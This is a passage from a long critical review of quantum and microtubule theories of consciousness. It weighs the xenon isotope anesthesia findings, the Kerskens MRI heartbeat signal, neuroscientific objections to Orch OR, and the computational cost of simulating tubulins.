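Li, Lu and colleagues suggest that xenon-129 may take part in conscious processing through its nuclear spin and so partly counteract its own anesthetic effect. Wiest calls the isotope difference "baffling" if anesthetics work only by standard chemical binding, but understandable if consciousness depends on a quantum state. Nobody has explained how a xenon nucleus would join such a state or how large the effect should be.

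The opposite result would have been at least as easy to explain. Stray nuclear spins often cause decoherence in quantum devices, and Wiest thinks anesthetics work by disturbing a delicate quantum state, so one might expect xenon with spin to disturb that state more and be the stronger anesthetic. The brain's water also contains many thousands of hydrogen nuclei for every xenon atom, and all ordinary hydrogen nuclei have spin. A supporter would have to explain why the few xenon spins matter so much more than the hydrogen spins.

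This explanation could be tested by comparing pure xenon isotopes on isolated NMDA receptors in a dish, a comparison Wang and Ozturk propose. If the difference arises because xenon takes part in consciousness, the isotopes should differ in animals but act identically on the isolated receptors. If they differed there too, the difference would not depend on consciousness.

The second explanation uses radical pairs, which also appear in a proposal about how microtubules assemble. Smith, Zadeh Haghighi and colleagues (2021), in *Radical pairs may play a role in xenon-induced general anesthesia*, start from an earlier finding that fruit flies under xenon give off magnetic signals consistent with free electrons. When the gas contained no oxygen, these signals did not appear. Smith and colleagues propose the following sequence:

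1. A reactive form of oxygen takes an electron from a tryptophan in the NMDA receptor, which leaves the two molecules as a radical pair with entangled spins.
2. A xenon atom next to the oxygen draws some of the unpaired electron's charge toward itself.
3. If the xenon nucleus has spin, it alters how the pair oscillates between the singlet and triplet states.
4. This changes the proportions of the chemical products, and with them the strength of the anesthesia.

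The model doesn't need a long-lasting or widespread quantum state. In some calculations, the pair exists for only about 18 nanoseconds. Magnetic influences a million times weaker than thermal energy can change the products because they act on the spins before the reaction finishes. With suitable values for the reaction rate, the loss of coherence and the magnetic coupling, Smith and colleagues could match the potency of both isotopes with spin to within 0.08.

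That margin comes from the small errors on the calculated doses. Scaling up the errors with the doses would give a margin of about 0.25, which many more combinations of values would satisfy. The model also assumes that potency is proportional to the share of pairs that react in the singlet state, but it doesn't include how the products affect the receptor. Xenon without spin has no effect in the equation, so the model can address why the isotopes differ, but not why xenon-132, the most potent of the four, causes anesthesia at all.

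Wang and Ozturk object that nobody has found such a radical pair where anesthetics bind. In the proteins thought to let birds sense magnetic fields, light creates the pairs, whereas the brain would need a chemical trigger. This objection is reasonable, but they also say that the radical-pair approach belongs to a view of the brain as a system with large-scale entanglement. This model involves only two electrons. Smith and colleagues do think entangled pairs could be important for consciousness, but their mechanism would work just as well if the pairs only adjusted a receptor that takes part in ordinary signaling between neurons.

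An external magnetic field also acts on the electron spins, so under the model, changing the field could change the relative potency of the isotopes. Experimenters could test mice in the Earth's field, in a shielded chamber and in a stronger field, and use isoflurane alone as a control. A change that occurred only with xenon would support the model, particularly if its size matched a prediction made beforehand.

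Wang and Ozturk's own explanation depends on chirality, or handedness. A chiral molecule differs from its mirror image as a left hand differs from a right hand. Nearly all amino acids in proteins have the same handedness, and the main lipids in cell membranes are also chiral. Electrons with one spin direction can pass through chiral molecules more easily than electrons with the other, even at room temperature. Wang and Ozturk suggest that xenon's nuclear spin interacts with electron spins and so affects how the atom passes through a membrane or into a receptor.

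In the model, half of the xenon-129 atoms have a spin direction that makes it easier for them to enter the target region and harder to leave, while the other half have the opposite spin direction and the opposite effect. The atoms lose their spin direction in about 10 seconds in the blood and 1 second at the target. Xenon-129 at first accumulates at the target faster than xenon without spin, but falls behind after about 3 seconds and reaches a lower final concentration. This raises the required dose by about 50 percent, close to the experimental result. If the spins lasted longer at the target than in the blood, xenon-129 would be the more potent isotope in the model.

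The difference almost disappears unless spin changes the atom's energy by more than about 20 millielectronvolts. Wang and Ozturk assume a change of 50, based on experiments with electron spins. But Smith and colleagues calculate a coupling between a xenon nucleus and an unpaired electron that is more than 100,000 times smaller, so the assumed value needs justification.

The model also implies that xenon circulates permanently. Atoms tend to enter the target in one spin state, flip, leave in the other and flip back. A gas at a uniform temperature cannot keep circulating in one direction without a supply of energy, and the model doesn't include one. Without one, a spin-dependent barrier could change how quickly xenon reaches the target but not how much is there in the end.

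One of the tests Wang and Ozturk propose needs no animals. Natural xenon is a mixture of isotopes, so chemists could let it dissolve in oil or in membranes and measure which isotopes remain in the gas above. If the isotopes with spin dissolved differently in chiral membranes but not in membranes of non-chiral fatty acids, the proposal would gain its first direct support.

### A heartbeat signal in brain scans

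Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses the spin of hydrogen nuclei in the body's water. The scanner aligns a small excess of these nuclei with a strong magnetic field, tips them with radio pulses and detects the signal they give off. Christian Kerskens and David López Pérez, who worked together at Trinity College Dublin, used these nuclei to look for quantum effects in the brain. In the abstract of *Experimental indications of non-classical brain functions* (2022), they conclude that they "may have witnessed entanglement" caused by brain functions related to consciousness.

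The argument comes from proposals for testing whether gravity is quantum. If an unknown system can entangle two known quantum objects, it cannot be purely classical. Here the known objects are hydrogen nuclei in brain water, and the unknown system is some brain function. The argument works only if the nuclei become entangled and the brain function causes the entanglement.

In their 2018 preprint *Experimental evidence of non-classical brain functions*, revised in 2022, Kerskens and López Pérez describe scans of 40 volunteers. They sent radio pulses every 45 milliseconds, too fast for the nuclei to recover between pulses, which suppressed most of the normal signal. They intended the sequence to detect zero-quantum coherence, a joint pattern in which one spin of a pair flips up as the other flips down.

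With each heartbeat, the remaining signal rose by up to 15 percent, usually for about 180 milliseconds. These bursts appeared in most of the brain. They vanished at the "magic angle", about 55 degrees to the scanner's field, where the magnetic interaction between spins cancels out. Their timing resembled that of heartbeat-evoked potentials, the brain's small electrical responses to the heartbeat, which MRI normally can't detect.

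Kerskens and López Pérez tried to rule out blood flow and movement as causes of the bursts. Four volunteers held their breath, which increased the flow in a large vein but did not change the bursts, and changing the thickness of the imaged slice had no significant effect either. An earlier version of the preprint, *Cardiac-evoked long-range quantum entanglement in the conscious brain* (2018), reports that tubes of solution next to the head showed no bursts, and that rapid breathing weakened the bursts at once, before blood flow in the brain could respond. Kerskens and López Pérez attribute this weakening to slight head movements, so the signal was at least sensitive to motion.

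The evidence for a link to wakefulness is weak. Two of seven participants in one part of the work said they had fallen asleep, and their bursts declined. In the final experiments, the volunteers were told to stay awake. The earlier version nevertheless says that the effect appeared in 40 people "if and only if they were awake". Sleep also alters heart rate, breathing and the movement of fluid in the brain. In the later conference abstract *Theoretical advances and physiological insights from experimental indications of non-classical brain functions*, Kerskens suggests that the signal disappears because a fluid-based cleaning process takes over during sleep. If so, the signal's disappearance need not reflect the loss of consciousness itself.

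The link to memory comes from a separate study by López Pérez, Bokde and Kerskens, *Complexity analysis of heartbeat-related signals in brain MRI time series* (2022). People's scores on short-term memory tests correlated with the complexity of their bursts. The researchers also propose the signal as a marker of aging, and age affects both memory and circulation. The correlation doesn't show that the process behind the bursts contributes to memory.

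### Does the signal show entanglement?

Kerskens and López Pérez inferred entanglement mainly because the bursts had no counterpart in conventional MRI signals and seemed too large for classical zero-quantum coherence, which had reached at most 5 percent of the conventional signal in earlier experiments at 4 tesla.

Warren Warren, a Duke University researcher who has worked on such signals since the early 1990s, rejected the inference in *Comment on: 'Experimental indications of non-classical brain function'* (2023). Warren explains that the known signals of this type come from pairs of water molecules many micrometers apart. Physicists describe these signals with quantum mathematics, but a modified classical equation gives the same result. The signals do not require the two spins to be correlated, let alone entangled. Warren puts their theoretical maximum at 41 percent of the full magnetization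 for one simple pulse sequence.

That maximum shows that 5 percent is not a general classical limit, although a classical signal might not get that large in the Dublin experiment, which used a different sequence and kept the magnetization low. Warren also argues that an accurate classical calculation for a living brain is impossible, because the signal depends on structure much finer than the scanner can resolve. If so, failing to find a classical explanation is weak evidence that none exists.

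Warren's most serious objection is that nuclear spins at body temperature are too disordered to be entangled. In a 3-tesla scanner, the hydrogen nuclei pointing along the field outnumber those pointing against it by only about one in 100,000, so the spins are almost completely random. A mathematical result from 1999 shows that a pair of spins so close to random cannot be entangled. Warren says this applies to coupled pairs at any temperature above about 0.01 kelvin, and the body is at 310 kelvin. For entanglement to be possible, the brain would have to make the spins far more ordered. Warren notes that the known exceptions involve magnetization tens of thousands of times higher or special forms of hydrogen gas.

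Warren adds that the published methods leave out too much for anyone to reproduce the experiment, including the strength of the magnetic gradients. The 2022 preprint does give gradient strengths and durations, so another laboratory could at least try to reproduce it.

In *Reply to Comment on: 'Experimental indications of non-classical brain function'* (2023), Kerskens and López Pérez answer that the classical interactions Warren described certainly did not produce their signal. Wiest defends them by saying that Warren offered no alternative classical account of it. Both points could be correct without making entanglement likely, because the bursts might have another classical cause, such as pulsing tissue, moving fluid or an unexpected effect of the rapid pulses. The temperature argument also applies whatever caused the signal.

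Kerskens has since changed his interpretation. The April 2026 version of *Evidence for Bures–Wasserstein Boundary Dynamics in the Living Human Brain* (Kerskens, 2025) attributes the signal mainly to double-quantum coherence, in which both spins of a pair flip in the same direction. The original scans had matched the predictions for zero-quantum coherence, with more than 99 percent of the variation explained, but even that evidently did not settle what produced the signal. In the new account, the scanner's pulses convert one kind of coherence into the other before detection.

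Kerskens now says that a test for entanglement between two spins is "thermodynamically obstructed" under these conditions, which largely concedes Warren's point about pairs. He still thinks the signal might reveal entanglement among many spins, but says this requires calculations nobody has completed. In his theory, which gives microtubules no special role, the signal comes from changes in the brain's shared fluctuations. He deliberately leaves open what physical structure carries them.

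An independent group could use the same scan sequence on a water-filled gel that pulses like a brain. If the gel produced similar bursts, consciousness would not be needed to explain them. The group could also record brain waves, heartbeat and head movement while volunteers fall asleep, and check whether the bursts follow wakefulness when the other measurements stay the same. If they did, the signal would be a useful marker of wakefulness, but showing entanglement would still require a result that no unentangled state of the spins could produce.

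## Why most neuroscientists reject the microtubule account

There doesn't seem to be a published figure for how many neuroscientists reject microtubule theories of consciousness. The closest surveys questioned people who study or follow consciousness research, not neuroscientists in general. *An Informal Internet Survey on the Current State of Consciousness Science* (Michel, Fleming and colleagues, 2018) collected 249 responses through social media, about 30 percent of them from neuroscientists. Global workspace theory, which holds that a perception becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many regions at once, was the most popular choice, at about 28 percent. The survey listed no quantum theory, so anyone who favored Orch OR had to choose "other". *An academic survey on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state* (Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues, 2022)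 covered an even more specialized group, 166 consciousness researchers surveyed at the 2018 and 2019 meetings of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness.

How the field treats these theories is better evidence. In 2022 the same association held a public debate between supporters of five theories that *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* calls prominent, none of them a quantum theory. Wiest, who supports the microtubule account, writes that scientists have generally considered lasting, large-scale quantum effects in microtubules extremely implausible since Tegmark published his estimate, and that critics often dismiss quantum theories of consciousness as "two mysteries explaining each other".

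Rejecting the microtubule account doesn't mean the field has settled on a better one. *Consciousness science* (Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, 2025) cites a review that counted more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness. It also cites an analysis of experiments on these theories, only 15 percent of which ended up challenging a theory.

Decoherence is the best-known reason for rejecting the microtubule account. Many logicians also reject Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem. The objections below would apply even if a quantum state could survive in a neuron.

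### Microtubules in other cells

Nearly all animal and plant cells contain microtubules, including the cells of the liver, which presumably isn't conscious. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, is harder for the microtubule account to explain because it consists of neurons. It contains most of the neurons in the human brain, yet people who lose it or grow up without one remain conscious. They mainly have trouble with movement, speech and some kinds of thinking.

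Hameroff answers that the arrangement of the microtubules matters. According to *Quantum theories of consciousness*, microtubules that point in opposite directions lie side by side only in the dendrites and cell bodies of neurons, so a liver cell would lack this arrangement. In Orch OR, these neighboring microtubules could produce the slow beats that are supposed to match brain rhythms.

This answers the objection about the liver but not the one about the cerebellum. The cerebellum's Purkinje cells have some of the most elaborate dendrites in the brain, and these presumably contain mixed microtubules too. A defender could reply that the cerebellum doesn't link its neurons into a large enough quantum state. But then the connections between neurons would determine which parts of the brain are conscious, and neuron-level theories already explain the cerebellum that way. Its circuits run largely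 in parallel, with few of the feedback loops through which distant parts of the cortex exchange signals. Microtubules would add to this explanation only if someone found a relevant difference between those in the cerebellum and those in the cortex.

Wiest sees the wide distribution of microtubules as an advantage, because consciousness could then have evolved from something that simpler cells already do. He points out that anesthetic vapors also slow or stop the movement of single-celled organisms and act on plants. He says a quantum state of microtubules would explain why the vapors work on organisms without neurons.

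That is hard to reconcile with his view that anesthetics are selective because they matter only where they disturb an organized quantum state. If a vapor stops a single-celled organism by disturbing such a state, the organism must have one, and it is hard to explain why a liver cell does not. If the vapor instead acts through ordinary chemistry, the organism is no evidence for the quantum state.

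### The colchicine objection

Colchicine, a drug for gout, prevents tubulin from assembling into microtubules. In 1995 the philosophers Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland objected that patients who take it do not lose consciousness. Penrose and Hameroff replied the same year that little of the drug reaches the brain and that microtubules in mature neurons are stable enough to resist it.

The reply seems right about gout patients. Colchicine mainly blocks the assembly of new microtubules, so it harms dividing cells more than mature neurons. The same problem limits what we can learn from the mice that Li and colleagues treated with vinblastine. Five weeks of the drug did not leave them unconscious, but vinblastine also enters the brain poorly.

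Experimenters can get around this by injecting colchicine directly into brain tissue. In rats, injections into the hippocampus kill many of the neurons there and impair learning. These results confirm that neurons need microtubules, which nobody disputes, but they don't show that consciousness depends on microtubules more directly, because colchicine also stops the transport of supplies inside neurons.

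A better experiment would break down most of the microtubules in an animal's cortex within minutes, while the synapses still had the supplies to work. If the animal stayed awake and responsive, that would be strong evidence against Orch OR. If it lost consciousness at once, the loss of transport along microtubules would probably be too slow to explain it, but the experimenters would still have to rule out direct effects on the cell membrane.

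### What neuron-level theories explain

In a 2006 essay in *Nature*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch and the physicist Klaus Hepp argued that ordinary neurobiology is far more likely than quantum mechanics to explain consciousness. Neuroscientists can already relate many details of experience to the activity of neurons. When each eye looks at a different picture, for example, a person usually sees one picture at a time, and the two alternate every few seconds although the pictures stay the same. Many neurons in the higher visual areas change their firing when the picture the person sees changes. Damage to a small part of the visual cortex can leave a person able to see shapes but not color.

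Neuron-level theories also offer an explanation of anesthesia, in which the breakdown of communication between brain regions matters more than the modest drop in firing.

These findings about neurons are specific, though they do not prove that firing neurons produce experience. Microtubule theories have no comparable evidence. Nobody has found a microtubule state that occurs when a person sees red but not when the person sees green. Hameroff and Penrose can accept all the findings about neurons, because in their theory signals at the synapses set the starting states of the tubulins. But this also means that the findings give no reason to include tubulins in an explanation of experience.

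Wiest suggests that neurons alone may not explain the size of human memory, among other things. In the Hopfield network, a standard model of associative memory, the number of patterns the network can store grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. A network of 100 neurons might reliably store 15 or 20 patterns. A quantum version could in principle store exponentially more.

But the classical limit is not very restrictive. In one experiment Wiest cites, people learned 10,000 pictures. At 15 to 20 patterns per 100 neurons, a Hopfield network would need 50,000 to 67,000 neurons to store that many patterns, and the human brain has more than 80 billion. Theorists have also designed classical networks whose capacity grows much faster than the Hopfield model's.

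Wiest's other example is human judgment. People often say that a woman named Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. They also answer a pair of questions differently depending on which comes first. The mathematics of quantum probability describes both effects well and has correctly predicted new ones. Wiest calls this circumstantial evidence and concedes that classical neural networks could conceivably account for it. It is weak evidence about the brain's physics. An ordinary computer can calculate quantum probabilities, so a brain could follow them without any quantum states in its neurons.

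### Do inhaled anesthetics share one target?

Supporters of the microtubule account think anesthesia is the biggest weakness of neuron-level accounts. Wiest argues that inhaled anesthetics probably work mainly through a single protein that evolution has hardly changed. He cites the correlation between anesthetics' potency and their solubility in oil, and notes that the effective dose of a given anesthetic varies little between species, even though their ion channels vary widely. He also cites an analysis in which no combination of ion channels could explain the evidence. He accepts that GABA receptors contribute to the effect of isoflurane, and suggests that secondary targets like these explain why the correlation with oil solubility is not perfect.

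Geneticists can test how much a protein matters for anesthesia by altering it in mice and measuring how much the effective dose of an anesthetic changes. Lor, Perouansky and Pearce (2020), in *Isoflurane Potentiation of GABA_A Receptors Is Reduced but Not Eliminated*, examined the GABA receptor mutation that makes mice resistant to etomidate and propofol. Kanaya, Kuwajima and colleagues (2025), in *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice*, studied a channel that releases calcium from stores inside the cell. *Altered Anesthetic Sensitivity of Mice Lacking Ndufs4* concerns complex I, which mitochondria need to produce energy.

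| Altered protein | Anesthetic | What the anesthetic had to suppress | Dose in normal mice | Dose in altered mice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GABA receptor | Isoflurane | Memory | 0.19% | 0.28% | 47% higher (not statistically significant) |
| Ryanodine receptor | Isoflurane | Righting reflex | 0.72% | 0.79% | 10% higher |
| Complex I | Isoflurane | Response to tail clamp | 1.23% | 0.44% | 64% lower |
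| Complex I | Halothane | Response to tail clamp | 1.28% | 0.52% | 59% lower |
| Complex I | Propofol | Righting reflex | 67 mg/kg | 38 mg/kg | 43% lower |
| Complex I | Ketamine | Righting reflex | 69 mg/kg | 106 mg/kg | 54% higher |

The GABA receptor mutation removes only about half of isoflurane's effect on the receptor, so the receptor may matter more to isoflurane anesthesia than experiments on mice with the mutation suggest. These mice lose the righting reflex at the normal concentration of isoflurane and need only slightly more to stop moving. Many researchers took this to mean that GABA receptors contribute little to isoflurane anesthesia, but nobody had checked whether the mutation protects the receptor from the drug. Lor and colleagues tested this by putting the normal and mutant receptors into cultured human kidney cells. Isoflurane made the normal receptor respond two to four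 times as strongly to GABA, and the mutant 1.5 to 2 times as strongly.

The evidence is cleaner for the ryanodine receptor. Kanaya and colleagues changed one amino acid in the receptor, which made it almost insensitive to isoflurane but otherwise left it working. The mutant mice developed normally and needed about 10 percent more isoflurane. When the researchers blocked the receptor in the brains of ordinary mice, the required concentration rose by about the same proportion, from 0.73 to 0.80 percent. If the effects of an anesthetic on its various targets simply add up, this receptor accounts for about 9 percent of isoflurane's effect. Inhaled anesthetics probably don't all share this target, since sevoflurane had no significant effect on it at about the clinical concentration.

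The complex I mice show the largest changes but are the hardest to interpret. The missing protein weakens the energy supply, so isoflurane may act on complex I itself or on ion channels in neurons already short of energy. General frailty doesn't explain the results, because the same mice were resistant to ketamine. The ketamine result also suggests that not all anesthetics work the same way.

Complex I also weakens the argument from similar doses across species. *Altered Anesthetic Sensitivity of Mice Lacking Ndufs4* notes that defects in complex I also make worms, and apparently children, more sensitive to inhaled anesthetics. So tubulin is not the only conserved protein that might explain why different animals need similar doses.

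None of these experiments excludes tubulin. If one target supplies 9 percent of the effect, others must supply the remaining 91, and tubulin could be among them. But Wiest makes the much stronger claim that microtubules are the *main* target. Nobody has made a mouse with a mutation that keeps isoflurane from acting on tubulin. If tubulin supplied four-fifths of isoflurane's effect, such a mouse would, by the same rough arithmetic, need five times the normal dose, a far larger change than any in the table.

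Injected anesthetics raise a different problem for the microtubule account. Etomidate makes normal mice unconscious, but a single mutation in the GABA receptor greatly weakens this effect. An anesthetic can therefore remove consciousness largely by changing the electrical activity of neurons, apparently with little or no direct action on microtubules. The change in electrical activity might then disrupt the quantum state, but if so, inhaled anesthetics could work the same way, and the theory would no longer need anesthetics to bind to tubulin.

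### Does collapse explain experience?

Even if experimenters found a quantum state in microtubules that disappeared under anesthesia, it would still be unclear why the collapse of that state should feel like anything. Patricia Churchland compared the explanatory power of quantum coherence in microtubules to that of "pixie dust in the synapses". A collapse, like the firing of a neuron, is a physical event that one can describe completely without mentioning experience.

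Chalmers thinks this objection applies equally to neuron-level theories. But neurons certainly fire, and their firing varies with what people experience. If collapse leaves experience just as unexplained, there is little reason to prefer a theory that also needs undiscovered physics and a quantum state nobody has observed.

Hameroff and Penrose answer that some form of experience, or a precursor of it, is a basic feature of the universe. Wiest defends a version of this view, panprotopsychism, in which the basic constituents of matter have a mental property that is not conscious by itself but can give rise to consciousness. He argues that adding such a property is legitimate because physicists have added others, such as electric charge. But physicists discovered charge through its effect on how particles move, whereas the property Wiest proposes neither affects physical properties nor responds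 to them, so no instrument could detect it. Wiest partly acknowledges this weakness in the comparison.

Orch OR also needs collapse to be a real event, and physicists do not agree that it is. *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory* (Allori and Bricmont, 2025) defends a theory in which particles always have definite positions and are guided by a wave that never collapses. This theory makes the same experimental predictions as standard quantum mechanics. If it is right, there are no collapses that could be moments of consciousness. Penrose's proposal makes different predictions about heavy objects in superposition, so experiments may eventually rule out one of them.

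A neuron-level theorist could also treat experience as basic and attach it to certain patterns of firing. Wiest anticipates this move but thinks it fails because a classical brain contains nothing that could be a *single* experience.

### Wiest's argument from the unity of experience

When someone looks at a red apple, different groups of neurons respond to its color and its shape, but the person experiences one thing that is both red and round. How separate contents come together in one experience is the binding problem. Wiest considers it the main reason to look for a quantum theory. His argument goes roughly as follows:

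1. A conscious moment combines many contents into a single whole.
2. Conscious states influence behavior, so this whole must have effects.
3. In classical physics, every part of a system responds only to its immediate surroundings. Someone who knew what all the parts were doing could predict everything without mentioning the whole.
4. A classical brain therefore contains no whole with effects of its own, and nothing in it could be the unified experience.
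5. An entangled state is such a whole. Measurements on entangled particles give results that no theory of separate particles with only local influences can reproduce.
6. The physical basis of consciousness is therefore an entangled state.

Wiest illustrates the third and fourth steps with a tornado. In his view, "tornado" is just a convenient name for the way many air molecules are moving, and the tornado does nothing that the molecules don't do.

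Tegmark had already argued that there is no binding problem. A guitar string's vibration involves the whole string, but a physicist can treat it as one thing by describing the string in terms of its frequencies. Thoughts could similarly be patterns across many neurons. Wiest replies that the observer chooses this description, and that a description in terms of parts is always available and leaves nothing out.

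Wiest is right that the description in terms of parts would predict everything, but that doesn't mean the whole has no effects. A tornado can destroy a barn by means of its air molecules. A heart consists entirely of cells that respond to their surroundings, yet it pumps blood, and hearts evolved because pumping blood is useful. A conscious state could be useful in the same way. For example, it might be a pattern of neural activity that lets an animal use an object's color, shape and location in one decision.

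A unified experience also may not need a unified physical basis. A sentence about a red, round apple describes a single object, even though it consists of separate letters. The brain might likewise represent color and shape as belonging to one object by making both available together to memory, speech and movement. Wiest could answer that this explains how the brain *uses* the two features together, not why a person *experiences* them together. An entangled state would be needed only if the experience requires a further explanation, which philosophers have long disputed.

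Even those who accept that experience needs a physical whole may doubt that entanglement forms the right kind. Particles become entangled with almost anything they interact with, which causes decoherence. Entanglement alone would therefore unite a brain with the skull and air around it, and one person with another. Wiest answers that the brain organizes its quantum state so that irrelevant entanglements cancel out. Each collapse then settles, he argues, where one conscious subject ends and another begins, but he doesn't calculate where that boundary would lie.

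Wiest says the theory could in principle predict when a subject divides, as in split-brain patients. In these patients, surgeons have cut the main bundle of fibers between the two halves of the brain, and some researchers believe each half then has its own experience. A neuron-level theory can explain this simply, because the cut fibers are axons that carried signals between the halves. Orch OR relies mainly on gap junctions to spread entanglement, which connect only neighboring cells. Supporters would have to explain how the two halves were entangled before the operation and why cutting axons ended the entanglement.

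The argument also depends on collapse. Wiest says that until a collapse occurs, an entangled state evolves as locally as a classical system does, and its unity has no physical consequences. If so, the argument doesn't support theories in which decoherence ends the quantum state without a real collapse. In the theory Allori and Bricmont defend, however, the motion of each particle can depend on the positions of all the others at every moment, so the unity could have physical consequences without a collapse. Which quantum states count as wholes, and when, depends on what quantum mechanics describes, which is unresolved.

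### Does entanglement give consciousness causal power?

Wiest claims his account also explains how consciousness could have evolved. An entangled state might compute or remember in ways that separate neurons cannot, so natural selection could favor animals that have one. If such a state is always conscious, consciousness would evolve along with it.

But the advantage would come from the physical state. By Wiest's account, the mental property doesn't affect matter, so an animal with the same quantum state and no experience would behave exactly the same way. He replies that such an animal is impossible because he has assumed that all matter has the mental property, though he admits that it may still be conceivable. A neuron-level theorist could equally assume that certain patterns of firing always come with experience, and then claim that those experiences evolved because the patterns are useful.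 Wiest can reject this only if his argument about unity succeeds.

Wiest also complains that classical theories make it a "massive cosmic coincidence" that fire hurts and ripe fruit tastes good. Entanglement doesn't obviously remove this coincidence. It might explain why the heat, the sight of the flame and the pain belong to one experience, but it doesn't explain why the state that makes an animal pull back from the fire is painful rather than pleasant. *Quantum theories of consciousness* argues that his account makes progress on the unity and causal power of consciousness, but relies on substantial metaphysical assumptions and leaves the particular character of experiences largely unexplained.

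## What a computer simulation of a brain would have to include

Suppose that consciousness does depend on microtubules, and that a programmer wants to simulate a human brain on an ordinary computer. How much the program has to include depends on what microtubules do:

- They might process information classically, as a computer chip does. The program then has to represent tubulins as well as neurons.
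- They might perform quantum computations that follow the Schrödinger equation. A program could still reproduce these, but the cost might be astronomical.
- They might undergo the non-computable collapse that Penrose proposes. No program would then be enough, however detailed.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes three objections to conscious computers: that consciousness is non-computable, that computing it would take too long in practice, and that it needs a particular kind of physics.

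### Tracking every tubulin

The classical picture comes from simulations in which each tubulin is in one of two states and its six neighbors determine when it switches. *Consciousness, Cognition and the Neuronal Cytoskeleton*, a later paper by Hameroff, mentions a form of learning in two simulated microtubules joined by the proteins that link real ones. Nobody has shown that real microtubules compute in this way.

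If they do, Hameroff and Penrose's figures give the number of operations a program would have to perform:

10^9 tubulins per neuron × 10^7 switches per second × 10^11 neurons = 10^27 operations per second for the brain

That is 100 billion times the total they get by counting only signals at synapses.

An exascale computer, the fastest kind of supercomputer now running, performs about 10^18 operations per second. Simulating the tubulins at the speed of a living brain would take a billion of these computers. At roughly 20 megawatts each, they would use about a thousand times as much power as humanity does now. A single machine would take about 32 years to simulate one second. It would also need 12.5 exabytes of memory to store one bit for each of the brain's 10^20 tubulins, over a thousand times more than such machines have.

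These figures could be too low, since calculating the effect of six neighbors takes several operations, and Hameroff and Penrose think a tubulin might have dozens of states. But the number of switches per second is little more than a guess. *Consciousness Connects Our Brains to the Fundamental Level of the Universe* (2001) also gives 10^27 for the brain, but with a hundredth as many tubulins per neuron, each switching 100 times as fast. In a podcast interview, Skeptiko's *133. Dr. Stuart Hameroff On Quantum Consciousness and Moving Singularity Goal Posts*, Hameroff uses 10^8 tubulins per neuron and gets 10^26. He argues that counting tubulins pushes the goal for AI far into the future.

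The brain probably lacks the energy for so much classical computing. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat, so if every switch erased a bit, 10^27 switches per second would take at least 3 million watts. The brain runs on about 20 watts. Roeloffs and Tuszynski estimate that it can process at most 6 × 10^20 bits per second classically, less than a millionth of Hameroff and Penrose's figure. A defender could reply that most switches erase nothing, but then the tubulins would have to switch almost without friction, even though water molecules constantly collide with them.

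A simulation might not need to follow every tubulin, just as meteorologists can predict the wind without tracking each air molecule. If microtubules only raise or lower a neuron's firing threshold, the simulation may need just a few extra numbers per neuron. It would need to represent individual tubulins if different patterns with the same average have different effects. Hameroff and Penrose suggest that they do, because the pattern could determine where the protein tau attaches, and so which synapses receive supplies. But this transport is slow compared with the proposed switching, so the simulation might not have to update this part of the model ten million times a second.

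Classical processing in microtubules would therefore make a brain harder to simulate, but not impossible. Hameroff accepts this in *How quantum brain biology can rescue conscious free will*, writing that such processing "would still be algorithmic and deterministic".

### The cost of simulating quantum computation

A quantum state assigns a number called an amplitude to each possible arrangement of a system. Squaring the amplitude's size gives the probability of finding that arrangement. A tubulin with two possible arrangements has two amplitudes. Two such tubulins have four, because each arrangement of one can occur with each arrangement of the other. Every additional tubulin doubles the number, so a general quantum state of N tubulins has 2^N amplitudes.

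The full quantum state of 50 tubulins has about 10^15 amplitudes. Each amplitude is a complex number that takes 16 bytes at the usual precision, so storing the state takes about 18 petabytes. Those 50 tubulins would make up only about 31 nanometers of a microtubule's length.

The current limit for simulating quantum computers in full is about 50 quantum bits (qubits). *Universal Quantum Computer Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer* (2025) describes a program that reaches this size on 4,096 nodes of the JUPITER supercomputer. To fit the state into memory, the program stores each amplitude less precisely. *Large-Scale Quantum Circuit Simulation on an Exascale System for QPU Benchmarking* (2026) reports that a single GH200 superchip, the kind JUPITER uses, has enough memory for 34 qubits at 8 bytes per amplitude. Each additional qubit doubles the memory needed, so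 48 qubits need 16,384 of these chips.

A 10-micrometer microtubule contains about 16,000 tubulins. A general quantum state of that microtubule has 2^16,000 amplitudes, a number with more than 4,800 digits. Better hardware would hardly help, since doubling the memory makes room for only one more tubulin. The simulation would also be slow, because even a change to one tubulin can require the program to update every amplitude.

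But many quantum states are much simpler than this. If 2 × 10^10 tubulins are in a superposition of just two overall arrangements, a program needs to store only two amplitudes and a description of each arrangement. The tryptophan model of Gassab and colleagues also takes fairly little computation, because a single photon's energy is shared among 10,400 tryptophans and so has 10,400 possible locations, not 2^10,400.

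The computing power needed also depends on what counts as a qubit. In the 2014 version of Orch OR, a qubit is an entire spiral path of dipoles. In one of the two patterns Hameroff and Penrose describe, eight such paths wind around the microtubule. If each path is one qubit, describing a microtubule takes only 256 amplitudes. However, Orch OR also requires entanglement between microtubules, and seven microtubules would have 56 qubits, more than the JUPITER simulation can handle.

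The exponential growth in computing resources is unavoidable only if the microtubules' quantum state spreads over a large share of their possible arrangements and is entangled in ways that can't be described more compactly. A quantum computer needs states this hard to describe to outperform an ordinary one. Hameroff and Penrose haven't specified what computation microtubules perform, so nobody can say whether a simulation could avoid this growth.

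### Why decoherence makes the simulation cheap again

A program has to store all the amplitudes because they can cancel. Suppose two routes lead a tubulin to the same final state, one with an amplitude of 1/2 and the other with −1/2. The amplitudes add up to zero, so the tubulin never reaches that state. A program that followed only one route would wrongly show the tubulin reaching it.

If the surroundings record which route the tubulin took, the two routes can no longer cancel. Each route has a probability of 1/4, so the tubulin reaches the final state half the time. The program can then choose one route with a random number and discard the other. It stores only one definite state for each tubulin, so the 10-micrometer microtubule takes 16,000 bits instead of 2^16,000 amplitudes.

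If Tegmark's estimate is right, quantum superpositions in microtubules decohere in about 10^-13 seconds. That is a million times shorter than the time between state changes in a tubulin that switches ten million times a second. The quantum simulation then becomes, as Tegmark concluded, a classical one with random numbers. It would produce the same range of behavior as the brain, with the same probabilities, but would not predict exactly what a particular brain will do.

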